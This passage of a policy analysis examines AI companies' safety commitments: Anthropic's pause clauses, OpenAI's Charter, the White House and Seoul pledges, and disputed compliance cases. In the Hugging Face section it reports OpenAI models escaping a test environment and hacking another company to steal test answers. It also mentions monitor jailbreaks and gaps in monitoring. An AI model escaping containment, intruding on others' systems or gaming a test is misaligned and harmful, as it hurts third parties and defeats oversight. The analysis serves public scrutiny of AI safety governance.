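The standard for ending the duty to wait is much lower than the standard for starting it. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its competitors before it has to wait, but it can stop waiting once it no longer believes its lead is significant. A credible rumour about a rival's next model might be enough to change that belief.

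Delaying also shrinks Anthropic's lead. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead, needs twelve months to make its new model safe, and considers a lead of three months or less insignificant. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, its lead falls to three months after a six-month delay. The duty to delay then ends with half of the safety work still to do, though Anthropic may continue the delay.

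The condition follows from Anthropic's view that a pause does little good once a less careful developer has caught up. It makes the clause most useful to a company with a long lead, which is already in the best position to wait.

### Reports, reviewers and approvals

Version 3 commits Anthropic more firmly to disclosure than to pausing. Anthropic "will" publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how it protects them, what risk remains, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

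These duties have produced substantial documents. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely, but also that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The second judgment suggests that Anthropic was not trying to reassure readers at any cost.

Anthropic must also get an outside review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. Redactions count as significant if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges them to be. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and may publish their criticisms, but they can't block a release.

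The policy isn't entirely consistent on this point. In the list of company plans, Anthropic promises an outside review of its reports at the automated-research threshold without mentioning redactions. But that list only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule presumably applies.

Anthropic has further duties if marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the trust, but in this case the board and the trust must both explicitly approve it. Anthropic also has to address how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to encourage regulation. This is stricter than OpenAI's framework, under which an internal group can take other companies' safeguards into account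 without announcing it.

The amendment procedure weakens this protection. The trust can refuse to approve a report that relies on marginal risk, but the board only has to consult it when amending the policy. The board could therefore remove the approval requirement over the trust's objection, as long as it published the change. Anthropic has already narrowed a smaller safeguard. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted reports. Version 3.4 requires the company to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

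### Has Anthropic declared the threshold met?

Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, but it based this on models it expected to build. The required finding had changed twice since February.

Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternative thresholds. The first is met if the company's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that could lead to further acceleration.

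"Doubled" here means that two years of progress happen in one, which is a demanding standard because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together multiply effective computing power by 9. Doubled progress would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, in a year. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve this.

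In version 3.4 Anthropic added a second baseline. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed much. If AI kept research at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half, progress would be twice as fast as without AI but no faster than before, so it would not meet the threshold.

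Anthropic reasons that a level trend may well stay level, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but Anthropic still revised the trigger for its own pause clause twice in under five months, then declared the trigger met a few months later.

Anthropic made the declaration in the documents for its stock-market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment of 10 November, the company wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", which it based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have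 met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one existing model and the prospectus concerns Anthropic's expected progress.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an outside estimate by METR, based on internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the change to AI. This supports the company's determination but does not settle it, because METR compared Anthropic's progress with the previous year's and not with research done without much help from AI.

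The determination does not by itself require Anthropic to delay anything. It probably meets the first condition of the scenario in which Anthropic is in the lead, which is that Anthropic will imminently develop a highly capable model. But that scenario also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, which would be hard to find when OpenAI has released a model that it rates High for self-improvement. The minimum duty to seek an outside review may not apply yet either, because it depends on a Risk Report covering a model that has itself crossed the threshold.

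### The freedom to pause

After version 3.0 appeared, some readers asked for clearer language, and Anthropic responded in version 3.1. It explained that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" development whenever it considered them appropriate, and that this had already been true under version 3.0. In the current appendix, Anthropic uses slightly stronger language, saying it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the three scenarios don't cover.

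In Hohfeld's terms, this is a privilege, which Anthropic already had. An outsider can't check how strongly the company has considered a pause. The sentence still makes clear that Anthropic may pause outside the three scenarios, so nobody can tell an employee who argues for such a pause that the policy leaves no room for it. It also gives investors warning of a possible pause, which became more important when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

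Anthropic used this freedom less than two weeks later, on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, moved from November to January. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports a new 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future ones. Before the November announcement, Anthropic had already paused some training after incidents with its models earlier in the year (Fortune, 2026).

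Amodei presented these steps as voluntary, and none of the three scenarios clearly required them. Anthropic will also decide when to end the delay. Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Here a permission led to a real pause, which is evidence that permissive language can have an effect. But nobody could have required Anthropic to begin the pause, and the policy gives nobody grounds to object if the company ends it early.

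Anthropic may adopt more formal rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company hopes to formalize its voluntary steps over time, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that it is preparing a policy framework on the pace of development. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise, too, depends on what the company believes. Amodei wants legislation for the whole industry, and Ortutay reported that it would include blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic's policy imposed much the same rule on the company alone until February 2026.

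## What do charters and joint pledges commit the companies to?

Two of the firmest promises AI companies have made appear in documents much shorter than a safety framework. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was about to build human-level AI before OpenAI did. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised not to build a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below a set level. OpenAI never said who would decide whether its promise applied, and the companies at Seoul kept that decision for themselves.

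### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The Charter covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race that left no time for safety, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did.

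"Commit" is obligatory language, but the trigger is loosely defined. The other project has to be close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI, and sound in its values and approach to safety. The Charter defines none of these conditions and gives only one example of a typical trigger, which "might be" a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. OpenAI didn't say who would make that estimate.

Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 65%. The rival passes the test in the example, but OpenAI doesn't think the rival is ahead, so it can keep competing. The rival may honestly believe that it is ahead. The clause may never apply in a close race, which is the danger OpenAI gave as its reason for the promise.

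The condition about values and safety is sensible, since helping a reckless project could make matters worse. But it also makes the commitment easy to avoid, because few companies think their main competitor is careful enough.

OpenAI added that it would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements". It could stop competing without anyone's agreement, although the Charter doesn't specify whether that means ending the training of new models, withdrawing products or something less. It could assist the other project only if that project accepted the help, and the project may not want a competitor's staff near its models. Courts often refuse to enforce an agreement to settle essential terms later, so this part of the promise would be weak even in a contract.

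The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival has met the conditions, or require periodic checks. In practice the decision would fall to the people running OpenAI, who would lose the most if it stopped competing. The Charter uses "must" only once, in a sentence that favors competing: to be effective, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

The clause now concerns the near future. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If that is roughly right, a competitor with similar models, such as Anthropic, probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could still argue that the clause doesn't apply because OpenAI is ahead or because Anthropic isn't careful enough.

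### The Charter after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions before agreeing not to object. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

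Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treated this as a renewal of the promise to step aside, and quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But it pointed out that the promise isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state, and would legally bind the company only if it were.

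The memorandum may give the promise a little more legal support than that suggests. It is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and both sides agreed to have a San Francisco court resolve disputes. California's attorney general would have a clear complaint if OpenAI took the Charter down. A complaint would be harder to make if OpenAI left the Charter online and ignored it, because the firm verb applies to publishing. The words about using the principles could be a second promise or just a description of the document.

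The memorandum also leaves room for OpenAI to edit the Charter. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, including any change to the PBC's mission. Amendments to the Charter aren't on that list or on the list of changes that need the nonprofit's written approval.

Six months later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work without mentioning the promise to step aside. In the closest passage, Altman writes that "we expect there will be periods" when OpenAI needs to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is a forecast, so OpenAI wouldn't break it by carrying on alone. It is broader than the Charter's promise in that it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead.

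Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but Altman's text does not go that far. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones. But in September, Not For Private Gain found that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, and found little public indication of how the company regarded it. The group asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on its mission whether it still stood by the promise and how it had prepared to carry it out.

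The restructuring also increased what investors stand to lose if OpenAI steps aside. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI essay from before the change, presented the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap limited how much investors could gain from winning a race, and OpenAI removed it in 2025.

### From the White House to Seoul

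The first major joint pledge came in July 2023, when seven American companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models internally and with outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and can't do, prioritize research on social risks, and build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

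Almost all of these commitments are procedural, so a company could keep all eight and still release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House list in nearly the same words and calls its items "current best practices". It then adds promises about what companies will do with dangerous models.

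| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Seven American companies | Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia |
| Main promise | Test, share information, secure models and report | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and follow it |
| Deadline | None for the list as a whole | The next summit, in France, for the framework |
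| Duty to stop | None | No development or deployment if mitigations can't keep risks below the thresholds |
| Change or expiry | Meant to last until regulation covers much the same issues | Approaches "may evolve", with public reasons |
| Enforcement | None | None |

### The Seoul promise not to build

In the strongest sentence of the Seoul text, which covers extreme cases, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy" a model if safeguards can't keep its risks below the thresholds. This promise binds each signatory separately and covers development as well as release, which makes it firmer than some of the frameworks that signatories wrote to carry it out. Google, Amazon and xAI agreed to the Seoul text, but the firm promises in Google DeepMind's and Amazon's frameworks concern release, and xAI says in its framework only that it "may" shut a system down.

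The trigger applies when mitigations "cannot" bring the risk down, so a company that hasn't yet found adequate safeguards may believe that it will and conclude that the sentence doesn't apply. The sentence before it partly closes this gap by requiring signatories to set out processes under which they continue "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. A company that can't honestly make that assessment should stop, even if it hopes to find a solution later.

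In both sentences, the companies judge their own models against thresholds they set themselves. In principle, a company could set its threshold at more than a 50% chance that a model would cause a million deaths, and a model with a 40% chance would pass. But signatories promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable risk. A company with such a threshold would have to defend it in public, which is probably the most useful constraint in the text.

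Governments could in theory have supplied an outside standard. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. Under the companies' text, their own thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" to which their home governments are party. If governments turned shared thresholds into such an agreement, a company that ignored them would at least be expected to explain why. Without one, the text calls only for input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate".

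Each signatory can also change its approach, including its approach to stopping, as long as it publishes an update with its reasons. The Seoul promise has no exception for competitors, so on a plain reading a signatory whose model is above its threshold has to stop even in a close race. Anthropic's policy has not required a delay in that situation since February 2026. Anthropic could answer that it has changed its approach and published its reasons, which the pledge seems to permit.

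Nobody enforces the pledge. When Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether the voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*).

### What the laboratory heads said in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, so that work to prevent risks could keep up. Within nine hours, the heads of three rival companies publicly supported him. Berkowitz (2026) recorded what each said in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The table adds the replies that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Axios in November, after it reported that many of their employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely.

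| Speaker | Statement | Condition or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, September | "We must slow the pace" | Democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead authoritarian rivals, chiefly China |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX, September | "Dario is right" | None stated |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, September | Agrees that "we need to pace the frontier" | None stated |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, September | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | "The details need working through" |
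| OpenAI, November | New safety requirements could slow its releases | Depends on the requirements |
| Anthropic, November | It may slow down or hold back, and keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe | None stated |

The quoted statements are weaker than Berkowitz's conclusion that the industry's leaders had "vowed to limit themselves". Altman said something was needed, Musk endorsed someone else's argument, and Hassabis approved of a direction. None of the three gave a date, an amount of slowing or a way to measure it. Amodei used "must", but his "we" could mean Anthropic, the industry or democratic countries, so it is hard to say who would break the rule by speeding up.

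Amodei's condition, like the strongest pause clause in Anthropic's own policy, depends on a lead. On his account, if American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, they can slow down by up to eight months in total before they create a serious national security risk. Nobody knows the exact size of the lead, and a company that wanted to go faster could choose a low estimate.

The companies had a legal reason to avoid firmer words, because competitors who promise each other to slow down may break antitrust law. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued four companies within a week, claiming that the September statements amounted to an illegal agreement.

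In an interview released the same day, Altman did say one thing that outsiders could easily check, which was that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision is about raising money, though, and doesn't limit how fast OpenAI trains its models.

The replies in November were no firmer. OpenAI said its new requirements might have a side effect, and Anthropic did not commit to a course of action. Six days later Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, but nothing it had told Axios obliged it to delay.

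Action on outside scrutiny came sooner. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include an on-site environment and rules for publishing results and resolving disputes. The pilot goes beyond OpenAI's framework, which requires outside testing only when the company thinks it is warranted and feasible.

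### What a pledge can do without an enforcer

The Seoul pledge worked best where it called for something visible by a fixed date. Ten of the sixteen original signatories were on METR's list of companies that had published a safety framework by March 2025. Some, including Anthropic and OpenAI, already had one before the summit, so the pledge doesn't account for all ten frameworks. The other six signatories weren't on the list, and no official body was responsible for asking them why.

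Pledges can also make legislation easier to pass, because a company cannot easily call a requirement unworkable after volunteering to meet it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, much as the companies had promised to do at Seoul. Legislators could have taken the idea directly from existing frameworks, so the pledge's influence is hard to measure.

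Critics benefit too, because a published promise lets them ask precise questions. Not For Private Gain can ask OpenAI whether it still intends to step aside for a safer rival only because OpenAI once said it would. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, used the September statements similarly. According to Berkowitz, he effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

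A promise that no one enforces may also reduce pressure for binding rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

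## What happened when commitments came due?

Few clear breaches of these commitments are on the public record, and several of those involve deadlines. More often, a company and its critics have read the same clause differently, or the company has changed the clause before it applied. Some commitments led to costly safeguards or delays. In nearly every case, the company itself decided whether it had kept its commitment.

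| Case | Commitment | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023–24 | Complete tests on schedule and by the stated method | Breach, admitted by the company |
| xAI, August 2025 | Release only models that lie less than half the time on a benchmark | Breach, unless coding models are exempt |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Protect against misalignment when a model rated High for hacking is in wide internal use | Contested reading |
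| Google, March 2025 and February 2026 | Report on significant new models, and retest after a material improvement | Contested readings |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect model weights from a defined range of thieves | Amendment before the duty applied |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Halt development of a Critical model until a safety standard exists | Partial pause, contested reading |

### Scores on the White House commitments

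The broadest evidence concerns the White House pledge of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the original seven signatories and the nine companies that joined later. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

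| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, but this partly reflects the scoring, since membership itself helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, so it had much less time than the others.

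Scores also varied widely by commitment. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, where they averaged 92%, but half of them got full marks by default because they had no models that produce either. The other half averaged 84%. Companies averaged 34% on bug bounties and other rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 23%, but only 17% fits the individual scores. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored more than two thirds, so the average can't be above 21%.

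A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail may help thieves. These reasons for not publishing are weaker for bug bounties, which achieve little unless outsiders know about them, but eight companies still scored zero on those.

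High scores can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They gave credit for any constructive step because the pledge didn't define what would be enough. They also couldn't tell how much of this work the companies would have done without the pledge.

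### Missed deadlines and a broken limit

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it reported several ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had completed one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional tests. Some tests also omitted standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance.

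The last of these is the most serious, since a test that underestimates a model's capabilities can miss a crossed threshold. Anthropic concluded that all the lapses posed minimal risk and that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. It deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but it was also the only judge of how much they mattered. It also concluded from them that its policy needed more flexibility, which it added in version 2.0.

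xAI broke a limit on what it could release. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out any model that lied at least half the time on MASK, the benchmark for lying under pressure. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, replied that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own.

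If the limit had no written exception for coding models, this was a clear breach, and it was easy to see because the limit was a number. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. xAI had also missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework. The draft it published in February 2025 was mostly placeholders, and the fuller version came six months later.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

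OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment in any "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, because a model that is good at hacking and has its own aims could get around the company's controls.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its monitoring of internal use wasn't good enough to count as such a safeguard. The monitors reviewed the model's activity after the fact, so they couldn't prevent harm. But OpenAI said it didn't need the safeguard yet. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguard only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It uses that term for the ability to carry out, without human direction,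 a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI said the model hadn't shown this ability.

Since January, a California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore the law. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with him.

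The critics' reading fits the text better. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in OpenAI's framework, but in the table column that describes the danger. The next column lists the safeguards, and its entry for misalignment doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI can reply that a safeguard should match the danger it addresses, and that the column's heading uses the word "guidelines". But staff checking what a High rating required would look in the safeguards column and find no exception.

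OpenAI's own reading also leaves it with a problem, because the company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied instead on substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found that the model kept making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours of work, which doesn't prove long-range autonomy but is a reason for doubt. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking because it couldn't rule that ability out. It didn't apply the same caution to autonomy, where doing so would have required a safeguard it didn't have.

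No outside body settled the dispute before the release. Nolan reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI applied the narrower rule before amending the framework, and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in a future version.

The High rating did lead OpenAI to add protections against misuse. It monitored conversations for dangerous requests and required heavy users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. Testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking the main monitor and found six universal jailbreaks (methods that reliably get past it). The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release, partly because it expected to catch people who used such methods.

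### Google's reports on Gemini

Google's disputes have been about which model releases require a report. In the White House pledge, companies promised to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report on it about three weeks later. The company described the March release as experimental and said that reports normally come with general availability. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international commitments.

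Google had a technical defence, since the White House text didn't set a deadline for each report. But a safety report is most useful before people start using the model, and the public could use this one despite its "experimental" label. Google chose the label itself, so under its reading of the commitment, it could delay a report by calling a release experimental.

In February 2026, the dispute was over an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that the new version, released on 12 February, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

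The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

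That inference is plausible but unproven, because a model can also score much higher by working on each problem for longer. The cause may not matter, though, because the clause covers any material increase in performance, and a jump from 31% to 85% seems material. If Google ran the extra tests before release, it may have met its duty to evaluate. But it failed to publish the results promptly, so outsiders had to rely on a spokesperson's word.

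### Anthropic's change before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, shortly before applying its stricter ASL-3 protections for the first time, Anthropic narrowed their security standard for model weights. The standard no longer required the company to stop thefts by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days later.

Anthropic presented the change as a clarification of which threats belonged at this level. Critics objected that outsiders did not know how many employees the exception covered. The change was small if only a few engineers had such access, but if most technical staff could request it, the standard no longer covered much of the insider threat.

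Anthropic amended the requirement before it applied, so the company didn't breach the text in force on the day of the release. There is also no public evidence that it would have failed the older standard. But the timing makes the change hard to assess, because when a company has to meet a requirement, it is most likely to notice that the requirement is impractical and also has the strongest motive to weaken it.

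The rest of the commitment did constrain Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic launched Opus 4 at ASL-3, after launching all its earlier models at ASL-2. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. It could do this without delaying the release for long, which made the commitment easier to keep than a promise to pause.

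Stricter consequences can distort a company's judgement about whether a model has triggered them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, wrote in a passage quoted by Gallagher that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a record with no breaches is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a company can also avoid a breach by deciding that a model is below the threshold.

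### The hack of Hugging Face

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models seemed to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which should have halted their development.

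One of the threshold's two alternative tests requires exploits "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, acknowledged that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough to meet it. The other test requires a new strategy against a hardened target and doesn't mention severity. The critics had a stronger case under that test, although people could still dispute whether the strategy was new.

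OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In August it said its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were at the High level. It didn't name the unreleased model.

The attack also reopened the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily say that long-range autonomy was missing. In its August account, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools. One could still argue that the framework didn't require the safeguard in test runs because they aren't a "large-scale internal deployment", but on that reading the clause didn't cover the setting in which the models escaped.

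### The halt clause and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that another model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described the finding as preliminary and said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
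| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

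OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September describe several pauses, but none mentions the duty to halt. The pauses caused real delays but not a complete halt, since work that met the new controls could continue throughout. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and described this as a requirement of the framework.

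OpenAI can defend its conduct on the wording, because the duty to halt lasts only until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. By 18 August, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements for its research, including stricter isolation from the internet and monitoring that alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. If those requirements were the Critical standard, OpenAI had specified that standard two weeks before confirming the rating, so the duty to halt never took effect.

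On a stricter reading, the threshold depends on what the model can do. If Astra was Critical on 1 September, it may well have been Critical on 7 August too, before OpenAI had confirmed it, and all further development of Astra should have stopped until the standard was ready. Any breach would have been short, and outsiders can't date it because OpenAI never announced when its standard was complete. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the clause better, since a model can be dangerous before anyone has confirmed what it can do. But OpenAI couldn't act on a fact it hadn't established, and it did take precautions while it was still testing.

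OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model reached Critical, but it had not published the update when it confirmed the rating. This wasn't a breach, because "expect" only expresses a forecast. Still, the missed update left the public without a written standard for judging the release.

An earlier amendment mattered more. According to Fortune, OpenAI dropped its limit of "medium" risk in April 2025. Under that limit, the company would have had to show that its safeguards reduced Astra's risk to medium. Under the 2025 text, it had to conclude that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI made this change sixteen months before Astra, so it can't have been responding to that model's test results, but the change gave the company more discretion in assessing Astra.

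It is unclear how much of the delay the framework caused. OpenAI tied its measures of 7 August to the possible Critical rating, but the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to that attack. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

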